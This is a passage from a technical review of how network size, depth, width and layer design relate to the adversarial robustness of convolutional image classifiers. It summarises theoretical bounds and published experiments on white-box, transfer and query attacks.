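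Demontis and colleagues also tested how "model complexity" affects attacks and found that simpler models were more robust. This seems to contradict the hypothesis, but by complexity they mean a model's capacity to fit its training data, which a designer controls through settings such as the number of neurons or the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They warn that the comparison makes sense only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

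One experiment used six kinds of classifier, each in a flexible and a constrained version, to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The target models were trained on 5,900 pictures and the source models on another 5,900, and the experiment was repeated ten times. Both neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, so they had the same operations and parameter count. They differed only in weight decay, a form of regularisation, which was zero in the flexible network and 0.01 in the constrained one.

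For all five kinds of classifier that have gradients, the constrained version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Constrained models were also better sources because their loss changed less when they were trained on a different sample of pictures, so an adversarial example made on one of them relied less on that model's quirks. As the formula predicts, the better aligned a source and target were, the closer the transfer attack came to matching the white-box attack. The main results also held on a second task, detecting malicious Android apps.

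This is good evidence that gradient size and alignment matter, but it is not evidence against the hypothesis, because the two neural networks did not differ in operation diversity or parameter count. Also, none of the classifiers in these experiments was convolutional. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) reviewed ten theories of why attacks transfer and judged that researchers had tested most of them under weak protocols. For the gradient-similarity theory, they list handwritten digits as the largest dataset and undefended feed-forward networks as the targets.

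### How many parameters a smooth network needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) make the strongest theoretical case for large networks in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the network's output anywhere in the input space, so a network that is robust in this sense has small gradients everywhere.

Suppose there are n training examples of d numbers each, and a family of functions with p parameters. The theorem has three assumptions:

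- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function with a limited slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as happens for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.
- The labels contain some noise, of variance σ², that nobody could predict from the inputs.

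Then, with high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − η satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. In other words, a network that fits its training data closely enough to have memorised some of the noise must be steep somewhere unless it has about nd parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a fixed function has Lipschitz constant L and the examples have random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, either the inputs where the function outputs +1 or those where it outputs −1 have total probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about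 nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is 153.6 million. The value of √(nd/p) is 7.2 for a network with 3 million parameters, about the size of DARTS, and 2.5 for one with 24 million, about the size of ResNet-50. These figures leave out the constants, so only their ratio is meaningful. Having eight times as many parameters lowers the minimum slope by a factor of 2.8.

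The larger network isn't necessarily 2.8 times as robust, or more robust at all, because the law gives only the least steepness that a network of a given size could have, and ordinary training does nothing to bring a network near that minimum. In the same units, the small network could have a Lipschitz constant of 40 and the large one 400, and both would satisfy the law. Jung and colleagues found that networks of equal size, which have the same minimum, can differ widely in adversarial accuracy. Robustness requires enough parameters, so a parameter count can show that a network is too small to be very smooth, but it can't rank trained networks by robustness.

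It is also unclear whether the law restricts networks of this size. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant d for real pictures to be an "effective dimension" well below the number of pixel values, because pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. For ImageNet, they cite an estimate of about 40 but use a figure in the thousands in their own calculation. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 40, nd would be 2 million, and both networks would have enough parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call their application of the law to real data "highly speculative".

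*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other distributions of inputs. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to classifiers. The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for classifiers because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the constant ten times as large but changes no prediction. The paper instead uses the average distance from a picture to the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class. Under similar assumptions, if a classifier fits its training data better than real patterns can explain, this average distance is at most about √(p/(nd)). A large average distance therefore again requires about nd parameters. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances, which suggests that size helps in practice and not only in the limit. But this distance depends only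 on the target model, so it doesn't measure the target's alignment with a source model.

Parameter count may not be the right measure of size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves a version of the law for two-layer networks without limiting the size of the weights, for data drawn from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution. This version measures size by the number of places where the network's function bends. Duplicate neurons add parameters but no bends, while a single convolutional filter can produce a bend at every position in the picture. For example, a layer of 64 3×3 filters applied at all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,728 weights but can produce 65,536 bends.

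### Width, depth and the arrangement of layers

The law sets a limit for whole families of networks. Other theoretical work calculates the size of a typical network's gradients, starting with its random weights before training.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that the arrangement of layers hardly matters at initialisation. The gradient at one pixel value is a sum over all the paths from that value to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Under the usual "He" initialisation, the weights into a neuron with k inputs are random with variance 2/k. A wider network has more paths, but each contributes less, and the two effects cancel. Regardless of width or depth, each entry of the gradient has a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

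The damage from a per-pixel attack depends on the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, which therefore grows as d × 1/√d = √d, where d is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 388 for a 224×224 colour picture, a common size for ImageNet. At initialisation, the damage therefore depends strongly on picture size and very little on the network's design.

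Ordinary training does not remove the effect of image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The trained networks' gradients grew in proportion to √d, even though all the networks had the same number of parameters. Strong adversarial training eventually removed this growth.

The theorem doesn't cover skip connections, and average pooling is an exception to it. Average pooling over k values gives each a fixed weight of 1/k, which is smaller than the typical random weight of about 1/√k. Averaging over separate 2×2 blocks should therefore halve the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of network, training 20 of each. One kind shrank the picture by average pooling, one by max pooling and one by convolutions that move in steps of two pixels. The networks with average pooling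 were the most robust, although the benefit was smaller than predicted, and clean accuracy was nearly equal across the three kinds.

Max pooling brought no such benefit, which weakens the idea that max pooling, rather than variety, made Devaguptapu and colleagues' random cells more robust. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the pooling windows in DARTS cells overlap and the networks differ in many other ways.

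Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, reached a more complicated conclusion about width and depth. They studied fully connected networks and measured how much the output changes, on average, under a random perturbation. For a network with L layers, m neurons per layer, o outputs and He initialisation, the change per unit of perturbation is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^{3}m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^{3}}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

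A smaller value means a more robust network. As the width m grows, the bound rises until m = L³/2, which is 32 neurons for a four-layer network and 500 for a ten-layer one, and then falls toward the constant √(o/d). Adding layers raises the bound.

The effect of depth reverses under "LeCun" initialisation, in which the random weights have half the variance. Each extra layer then multiplies the bound by about 0.71, so deeper networks are more robust. But the signal also fades from layer to layer, which makes such deep networks hard to train.

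A wide network can satisfy both the upper and lower limits in these results, although the results seem to disagree. Zhu and colleagues cite two analyses from 2021 in which the bound on sensitivity grows with the square root of width, so that larger networks look less robust, whereas in Bubeck and Sellke's law robustness requires many parameters. The 2021 analyses and most of Zhu and colleagues' results give an upper limit on average sensitivity when training barely moves the weights from their random starting values, and that limit can grow without the actual sensitivity growing. Bubeck and Sellke give a lower limit on the steepest slope of any network that fits noisy labels, however it was trained.

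The two results on depth conflict less than they seem to. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem, the gradient of each output has length about 1, so a random perturbation of length ε moves each output by about ε/√d and all o outputs together by about ε√(o/d). Zhu and colleagues' bound approaches this last value for very wide networks with He initialisation. The two analyses differ only for networks that are narrow relative to their depth, where the bound may be loose, and for LeCun initialisation, which the earlier theorem doesn't cover.

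Neither analysis can predict how trained networks will rank. Zhu and colleagues' measure also averages over random perturbations, whereas an attacker chooses the worst one. On a CIFAR-10 image, a random perturbation has about 2% of the effect of one of the same length along the gradient.

### Operation diversity

The number of distinct operation types does not appear in any of these results. Bubeck and Sellke's version for deep networks applies to many convolutional designs because it allows skip connections and counts a shared weight only once, but the only features of a design it uses are the parameter count and the depth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result on average pooling implies that a network should have smaller gradients whether it is made more varied by adding average pooling or less varied by replacing all its max pooling with average pooling.

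In *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) derive guarantees on the clean and adversarial accuracy of adversarially trained networks when a search chooses their activation functions, skip connections and filter sizes. The guarantees depend on which options a network uses, and they do not improve just because it uses many different ones. The analysis does not cover transfer.

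Operation diversity could still protect a network by making its gradients less aligned with those of the attacker's source model. If the source consists mostly of separable convolutions and the target mixes five types of operation, their gradients may differ enough that the attack transfers poorly. But the protection would then come from the difference between the two networks. A plain target might be equally safe from a varied source, and the varied target might become vulnerable if the attacker built a source from similar cells. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found that some convolutional designs resemble the rest much less than others do, though they compared internal activations, not gradients.

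An experiment could distinguish these explanations by attacking plain and varied targets from both plain and varied sources. If diversity itself protects a network, the varied targets should resist attacks better whichever source the attacker uses. If dissimilarity is the cause, each kind of target should better resist attacks from the other kind of source.

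## Comparisons of ready-made networks

The closest existing evidence comes from networks that other people designed and trained. A researcher downloads them, attacks them all in the same way and compares the results. This evidence is observational, because the researcher doesn't choose how many parameters each network has or how it was trained.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). They began with white-box attacks on a common set of 1,000 images, leaving out those that a network misclassified before the attack, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign each image to a randomly chosen wrong class.

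Larger networks were not consistently more robust. AlexNet, an eight-layer network with 60 million parameters, needed the largest changes to be fooled, and MobileNet-0.50-160, a network of separable convolutions with 1.4 million parameters, was among the easiest to fool. But the two VGG networks, which have more than twice AlexNet's parameters, were less robust than AlexNet, and NASNet, with 89 million, was less robust still. Networks of the same family were similarly robust despite large differences in size, though deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks did slightly better than shallower ones when robustness was measured by the largest change to any pixel value. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size for robustness.

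They also found a link with clean accuracy. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and a for the share of unaltered pictures classified correctly,

$$\text{distortion}\approx 0.062+0.029\,\ln(1-a)$$

For AlexNet (a = 56.9%) this gives 0.038, or about 10/255, and for NASNet (82.7%) it gives 0.011, or about 3/255. Each halving of the error rate lowers the value by 0.02. The line describes the best robustness at each level of accuracy, not the typical robustness, because it was fitted to only six networks on the edge of the trade-off. MobileNet-0.50-160 is about as accurate as AlexNet but falls far below the line, so low accuracy doesn't make a network robust.

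The trade-off did not appear in a larger and newer sample. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, attacked 326 ImageNet networks with FGSM and PGD and divided each network's adversarial accuracy by its clean accuracy. This score rose with both clean accuracy and parameter count. The result supports the part of the hypothesis about parameter count, but the attacks were white-box and many of the networks were not convolutional. A modern training recipe also raised the average score of 19 designs from 0.12 to 0.47 without changing their parameter counts.

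### Reading the transfer matrix by target

Su and colleagues ran transfer attacks on all 306 ordered source-target pairs of 18 networks. Adversarial examples made on either VGG network were effective against every other network. Those made on most other networks worked mainly within the same family. Nearly all examples transferred between ResNets, DenseNets or VGGs of different depths. Transfer sometimes worked better in one direction, as when examples made on VGG-16 transferred readily to Inception-v2 but those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG.

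These findings are mostly about sources. The evidence about targets is in the columns of the matrix, where two biases make small, inaccurate networks look more fragile than they are. First, a transfer counted as a success even if the target would have misclassified the original picture too. AlexNet classifies 56.9% of pictures correctly and NASNet 82.7%, so AlexNet misclassifies at least 1 − 56.9/82.7 = 31% of the pictures NASNet gets right, even without an attack. Second, when the target took smaller pictures than the source, Su and colleagues cropped the altered picture to its centre. A network that takes 128-pixel pictures therefore received only a third of the area of a 224-pixel one.

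The comparison of VGG-16 with Inception-v2 mostly avoids these problems, because both take 224-pixel pictures and their clean accuracies are close (71.5% for VGG-16 and 73.9% for Inception-v2). Adversarial examples from Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG-16, even though VGG-16 is slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters against Inception-v2's 11 million, and a much plainer design. In this comparison, the larger, plainer network is the harder target, which agrees with VGG-16's first place in Devaguptapu and colleagues' transfer table.

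The linear formula for transfer partly explains why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. With a Euclidean budget, the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever network is the source. The difference must then come from the size of the target's gradient, how low its loss was to begin with, or the curvature that the formula ignores. The white-box results are consistent with this, since VGG-16 needed larger changes than Inception-v2. But the clearest example of lopsided transfer comes from a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255, nearly ten times the budget at which the linear approximation already breaks down. VGG remained the best source at a budget of 0.1, or about 26/255, which is still above that level.

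An attacker can also remove most of VGG-16's advantage by choosing VGG-19 as the source. This choice is plausible because Su and colleagues recommend VGG networks as sources for transfer attacks.

Later results suggest that large, plain networks do not consistently resist transfer attacks. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports the success rates of 20 transfer attacks on a range of targets. The average rates are 4% for AlexNet, 13% for ShuffleNet V2, 19% for GoogLeNet, 24% for MobileNet V2, 28% for VGG-16 and 37% for DenseNet-201. The two large, plain designs, AlexNet and VGG-16, differ widely. ShuffleNet V2, a phone-sized network with 2.3 million parameters, was harder to fool than VGG-16 in 18 of the 20 attacks. However, in *NAT* (2025), which tests trained networks that generate perturbations, the small SqueezeNet was easier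 to fool than ResNet-152 in 18 of 20 cases, with average success rates of 81% and 70%.

### Query attacks on families and on diverse designs

Query attacks do not require choosing a source network. *From Attack to Defense* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them on downloaded ImageNet networks. SimBA uses the network's scores and tries small changes one after another, keeping those that help. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack use only the predicted class. They start from a picture that the network already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

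The comparison used 1,000 test pictures that every network classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy could not directly distort it. A network counted as more resistant if the successful adversarial example contained more noise, defined as 1 minus the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard score of how alike two pictures look.

The first experiment used five ResNets, four VGGs and three DenseNets. Within each family, attacks needed more noise to fool deeper networks. For one picture of an airship, HopSkipJump needed 8.4% noise against ResNet-18, 16.3% against ResNet-50 and 28.6% against ResNet-152. A fourth attack, MGAAttack, which starts from transferred examples and improves them with queries, also succeeded less often against deeper networks. Depth and parameter count rise together in all three families, so the experiment can't show which better predicts resistance.

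The order was reversed between the families. Under HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, the VGGs, which have the most parameters, took the least noise to fool, and the DenseNets, which have the fewest, took the most.

The second experiment compared eight different designs. The table gives the mean noise and its standard deviation.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | SimBA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
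| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 0.035 ± 0.041 | 0.024 ± 0.036 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 0.039 ± 0.043 | 0.055 ± 0.061 |
| Inception V3 | 27.2 | 0.038 ± 0.046 | 0.058 ± 0.071 |
| Xception | 22.9 | 0.050 ± 0.048 | 0.083 ± 0.080 |
| DenseNet | 14.1 | 0.036 ± 0.040 | 0.081 ± 0.077 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 0.045 ± 0.044 | 0.081 ± 0.088 |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 | 0.029 ± 0.036 | 0.028 ± 0.038 |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 2.3 | 0.021 ± 0.031 | 0.015 ± 0.029 |

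(The study gives the parameter count of DenseNet-169 but the noise of DenseNet-161, which has about 29 million parameters. The correlations below are the same with either count.)

A network's parameter count barely predicts how much noise HopSkipJump needs to fool it. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each network's place when ranked by parameters and by noise, is 0.11. Kendall's is 0.04, because the larger network needed more noise in 14 of the 28 pairs and less in 13, with one tie. VGG-19 is nearly as easy to fool as ShuffleNet V2, despite having 63 times as many parameters. GoogLeNet needed more than three times as much noise as VGG-19, with a twentieth of the parameters.

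Juraev and colleagues suggest that middle-sized networks are the most robust. However, the three networks in their middle group, GoogLeNet, Inception V3 and Xception, are closely related. GoogLeNet is the first Inception network, and Xception reworks the Inception design with separable convolutions. With only eight networks in the comparison, we can't tell whether any advantage comes from medium size or from the Inception lineage.

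The standard deviations are about as large as the means, or larger. If they describe the spread over the 1,000 pictures, the standard error of each mean is about a thirtieth of its standard deviation, or 0.003 for Xception. In that case, the gap between Xception and VGG-19 is real, but Xception, GoogLeNet and the DenseNet are effectively tied. Noise can't be negative, so a spread this wide also means that many pictures needed very little noise and that the ranking depends heavily on the few that needed a lot.

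How networks rank in robustness also depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Juraev and colleagues trained all the networks themselves, each for 200 epochs with the same batch size and learning rate. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack needed more noise to fool the light networks than the middle-sized and heavy ones, though the middle-sized networks were still the hardest to fool with SimBA. On CIFAR-100, the advantage of deeper networks within a family did not hold either. The weakness of MobileNet V2 and ShuffleNet V2 on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to their training or the images as to their design.

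### Why relatives are not independent evidence

Networks in the same family share building blocks and usually training code. Their results under an attack can therefore be guessed from one another. For example, the results for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 suggest the result for ResNet-101, so testing it adds little. Counting it as an independent observation makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

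Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n networks come in families of m, and robustness has a correlation of ρ between members of a family, then for estimating an average the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent networks. Juraev and colleagues' first experiment has 12 networks in three families, or four per family on average. If ρ were 0.9, those 12 would be worth 3.2. Its comparison between families is in effect a ranking of three things, and three things fall into exactly the reverse order of size by chance one time in six. The 306 pairs in the transfer matrix are similar. They come from 18 networks, each of which appears in 34 pairs, so one odd network affects a ninth of the matrix.

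Comparisons within a family avoid the problem because whatever the members share cancels out, but they test only whether enlarging a given design makes it more resistant. For query attacks on ImageNet, it did in all three families, much as in the 2021 study's white-box results for its ImageNet families. Across unrelated designs, the correlation between size and resistance is close to zero. Pooling the two kinds of comparison gives a figure that depends mostly on how many networks from the same family the researcher happened to include.

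### Newer convolutional networks

Most of these networks date from before 2019. ConvNeXt, published in 2022, is the main convolutional family since then. It uses design features from transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture through attention rather than sliding kernels. Researchers have been slow to include ConvNeXt in comparisons. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, still uses ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as its convolutional networks.

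In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran query attacks on VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception V3, ConvNeXt-Tiny and one transformer. They divided the average number of queries by the success rate, so a higher score means a network is harder to attack. Under most attacks, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored higher than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception V3 came close to ConvNeXt-Tiny and sometimes scored higher. It also had a high query count in the original Square Attack tests.

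Zheng and colleagues conclude that models with more complex designs are more robust. The result is nearly the opposite if complexity is measured by parameter count. VGG-19 has about five times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-Tiny and was among the easiest targets, and ResNet-50 is almost the same size as ConvNeXt-Tiny.

The transfer tests covered 12 networks in four families. Adversarial examples transferred well within every family. Of the examples made on other families, those from ConvNeXts worked best on ResNets, but examples also transferred readily in both directions between ConvNeXts and Swin networks, which are transformers. Whether two networks both used convolution therefore did not reliably predict how well examples would transfer between them.

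*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong et al., 2023) tested transfer attacks among a larger set of networks. Attacks made on ConvNeXts transferred best, as those made on VGG had in 2018. Among convolutional networks with adversarial training, ConvNeXts were also the hardest to attack by transfer. They did well under white-box attack too. Among the study's own adversarially trained ResNets and ConvNeXts, the larger network was more robust to white-box attack in 17 of the 21 possible pairs. But the ConvNeXts are newer as well as mostly larger. The smallest of them, with 48 million parameters, kept 54.3% accuracy under a strong white-box attack, compared with 46.7% for ResNet-152, which has 57 million.

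Djilani and colleagues separate query attacks from transfer attacks most clearly. They tested both kinds on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 4/255. All the targets in the table had adversarial training. The three ResNets shared one recipe, and the two ConvNeXts, from Liu, Dong and colleagues, shared a more elaborate one. Square and SignFlip are query attacks, and MI-FGSM and LGV are transfer attacks. The table gives each attack's success rate, which is how often it changed the prediction, in per cent.

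| Target | Parameters (millions) | Square | SignFlip | MI-FGSM | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 20.58 | 4.60 | 1.28 | 2.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 16.05 | 4.29 | 1.68 | 2.92 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9 | 15.09 | 3.79 | 1.34 | 2.58 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 8.90 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 8.56 | 1.42 | 0.49 | 1.07 |

Among the ResNets, those with more parameters resisted both query attacks better. The smallest network was the hardest to fool with all ten transfer attacks that Djilani and colleagues tried, including the two in the table. The source network was usually an ordinarily trained WideResNet-50-2, the same design as the largest target, so this may be because its gradients align better with those of the larger targets. The differences are also tiny. Transfer attacks from an ordinarily trained source hardly work on adversarially trained targets, and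 using an adversarially trained source raised success rates against them by about 6 percentage points on average.

ConvNeXt-L has more than twice as many parameters as ConvNeXt-B, but the Square Attack's success rate was only 0.34 points lower against it, a difference within sampling error. The success rate was much lower against the ConvNeXts than against the ResNets, but this can't be attributed to size because the two families also differ in training recipe and design.

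### What the comparisons imply for operation diversity

None of these studies counts operation types, so their evidence on diversity is indirect. The Inception family is the most relevant because its blocks are the closest hand-designed equivalent of a varied cell. Each block applies convolutions of several sizes and a pooling operation in parallel and stacks the results. Juraev and colleagues credit such features for the good results of their middle group, and Inception V3 also did well against Zheng and colleagues' query attacks.

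The advantage can disappear under transfer attacks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer attacks between networks trained on medical images. Inception-v3 was the easiest convolutional target, with success rates of 81% to 82% whichever network the examples were made on, and ResNet-50 was the hardest, at 72% to 74%. Inception-v2 was also an easy target for examples made on VGG-16.

Whether a network uses separable convolutions is a poor predictor of its resistance, because networks that use them occur at both ends of the ranking. Of the eight designs, Xception took the most HopSkipJump noise to fool, while MobileNet V2 and ShuffleNet V2 were among the three that took the least. ConvNeXt, which also uses separable convolutions, resists query attacks well.

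The number of operation types predicts resistance no better. Apart from its final layers, VGG-19 has two types, ordinary convolution and max pooling. ShuffleNet V2 has four, because it adds separable convolutions and a path that carries half the channels forward unchanged, yet all three attacks needed less noise to fool it than to fool VGG-19. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny have three types each but differ widely in resistance. NASNet, whose cells were found by automated search and combine separable convolutions, max and average pooling, and skip connections, was less robust than AlexNet and VGG under white-box attack.

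Counting each kernel size as a separate type would raise the Inception networks' counts the most. The new counts would fit the ImageNet query results better but the medical results worse.

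## Experiments under one training recipe

Pretrained networks differ in their training as well as their architecture. Researchers can remove the training differences by training every network on the same data with the same settings. They can then change the width, the depth or a single operation and see whether resistance to attacks changes.

### Wider and deeper networks

Mądry and colleagues compared two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10. In most layers, the "wide" network had ten times as many filters as the "simple" one. This gave it roughly a hundred times as many parameters, since most convolutions had ten times as many input and output channels. They trained both networks on ordinary images, then again from scratch with adversarial training. For the transfer attacks, they trained further copies from new random weights, so the network used to craft an attack was separate from its target even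 when both had the same design.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, after seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The source model always had the same kind of training as the target model.

| Target | Clean | White-box | Simple source | Wide source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary training | 92.7 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2 | 4.1 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Simple, adversarial training | 79.4 | 47.1 | 57.7 | 65.2 |
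| Wide, adversarial training | 87.3 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 64.2 |

Mądry and colleagues concluded that attacks transfer less well when networks have more capacity (size). With adversarial training, accuracy was 57.7% when one simple network was used to attack another, and 64.2% when one wide network was used to attack another. But the source and target were both larger in the second case, and the wide network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was also 7.9 percentage points higher.

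Dividing each score by the target's clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified pictures that the target still classified correctly under attack. When the source had the other design, the simple target kept 82% of its clean accuracy and the wide target 83%. When the source had the same design, they kept 73% and 74%. The wide network's advantage is therefore almost entirely in clean accuracy. Using a source of the target's own design lowered each target's share by about nine points, as one would expect if resistance to transfer depends on how well the two networks' gradients align. The wide network had no advantage under white-box attack either, keeping 57% of its clean accuracy while the simple network kept 59%.

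With ordinary training, the ranking depends on the source network. The wide target did better than the simple one against attacks from a simple source and worse against attacks from a wide source. These scores also contain a smaller version of the anomaly in the 2021 transfer table. An attack from a separate copy of the wide network left 0.0% accuracy, while an attack with the same number of steps using the target's own weights left 4.1%. Differences of a few points this close to zero are too unreliable for ranking networks.

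Size mattered more clearly among small networks. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The small networks could learn the task from ordinary pictures, but under adversarial training they ended up giving the same answer for every picture. This is evidence that adversarial training requires a minimum network size, consistent with the theoretical lower bounds, but not that a network well above the minimum gains resistance by growing further. When Mądry and colleagues doubled the number of filters in an already large, ordinarily trained digit network, its accuracy on transferred examples rose only mildly.

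Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, varied depth instead of width to study which networks are good sources of transferable adversarial examples. They trained fully connected networks with 500 neurons in each hidden layer on handwritten digits, and attacked them using FGSM with a large perturbation budget of 40/255. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

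| Source | Target: 0 hidden layers | Target: 2 | Target: 4 | Target: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hidden layers | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

(They report that all the networks had a test accuracy above 98%, which a network with no hidden layers cannot normally reach on this task, so the label "0" may be wrong.)

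Deeper sources produced much weaker attacks, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues advise attackers against using them. The rows are a better test of the hypothesis about complexity than the columns, because along each row the source stays the same while the target gets deeper. The success rate within a row varies by less than five points, with no steady trend. The network with eight hidden layers was no harder to fool than the one with two, although it has more than three times as many parameters.

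Their convolutional networks gave a different result. They trained ResNets with 20, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 10/255. Each of the three, used as a source, allows one comparison between the other two, and the deeper target was harder to fool every time:

- From ResNet-20, the attack succeeded on 70.4% of pictures against ResNet-44 and 64.0% against ResNet-56.
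- From ResNet-44, it succeeded on 65.4% against ResNet-20 and 57.1% against ResNet-56.
- From ResNet-56, it succeeded on 66.2% against ResNet-20 and 62.9% against ResNet-44.

Clean accuracy cannot explain these gaps, because ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 differ by only 0.1 points on unaltered images. The gaps are good evidence that a larger network can resist transfer attacks better than a smaller one in the same family, although they come from one trained copy of each network and a single-step attack.

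Such a ranking may be of little use for comparing networks of different families. In the same experiment, a DenseNet was the easiest target for attacks from ResNet-20, which succeeded on 71.6% of pictures, but by far the hardest for attacks from ResNet-56, which succeeded on 40.3%. A better attack can also remove much of a network's apparent resistance. Wu, Zhu and colleagues suspected that small local fluctuations in the source network's loss were spoiling its gradients, so they averaged the gradient over 100 copies of each picture with random noise added. This raised the success rate of ResNet-20's attacks on the DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%.

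The two studies got different results for large source networks. In Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks, the wide source did more damage than the simple one to both targets, whereas Wu, Zhu and colleagues mostly found that larger sources did less damage. Width and depth may affect a source differently, so parameter count may be too coarse a measure even for the attacker's network.

### Moving parameters within a network

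Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, asked where a network's parameters should go. They started from WRN-34-10, a wide ResNet that researchers often use to test defences. It has three stages, each with five residual blocks (pairs of convolutions with a skip connection around them). The number of channels doubles at each new stage, so the last stage holds about three quarters of the parameters.

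Researchers varied the number of blocks in each of a network's three stages, using one, three, five, seven or nine, and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial training. They measured accuracy under 20 steps of white-box PGD at 8/255. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and accuracy varied by about six points among networks of about 20 million parameters. The standard design ranked 45th in robustness. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The most robust network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages, and about half as many parameters as the standard design.

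Huang and colleagues then changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages made the network less robust, and removing them from the last stage made it more robust. Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width had a similar benefit and left a network of 17 million parameters. But narrowing it to 20% hurt robustness, and removing the stage altogether lowered it by two points compared with the standard design.

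They then scaled the narrowed network up and down, keeping its proportions. The table compares these networks with WRN-34-12, a slightly enlarged version of the standard design. The last column is PGD accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | PGD ÷ clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed, scaled by 0.25 | 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 | 63.1 |
| Narrowed, scaled by 0.5 | 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 | 64.1 |
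| Narrowed | 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 | 63.2 |
| Narrowed, scaled by 1.5 | 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 | 63.1 |
| Narrowed, scaled by 2 | 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 | 62.8 |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.46 | 87.20 | 53.09 | 60.9 |

Among the five narrowed networks, PGD accuracy rises with every increase in parameter count, but the gains shrink quickly and the last column is nearly constant. A 64-fold increase in parameters made the network better at classifying both clean and attacked pictures, but the attack still succeeded on about 37% of the pictures the network had classified correctly beforehand. Changing the proportions did reduce the attack's success. The narrowed network with 4.27 million parameters had a higher PGD accuracy than WRN-34-12, which has almost 16 times as many.

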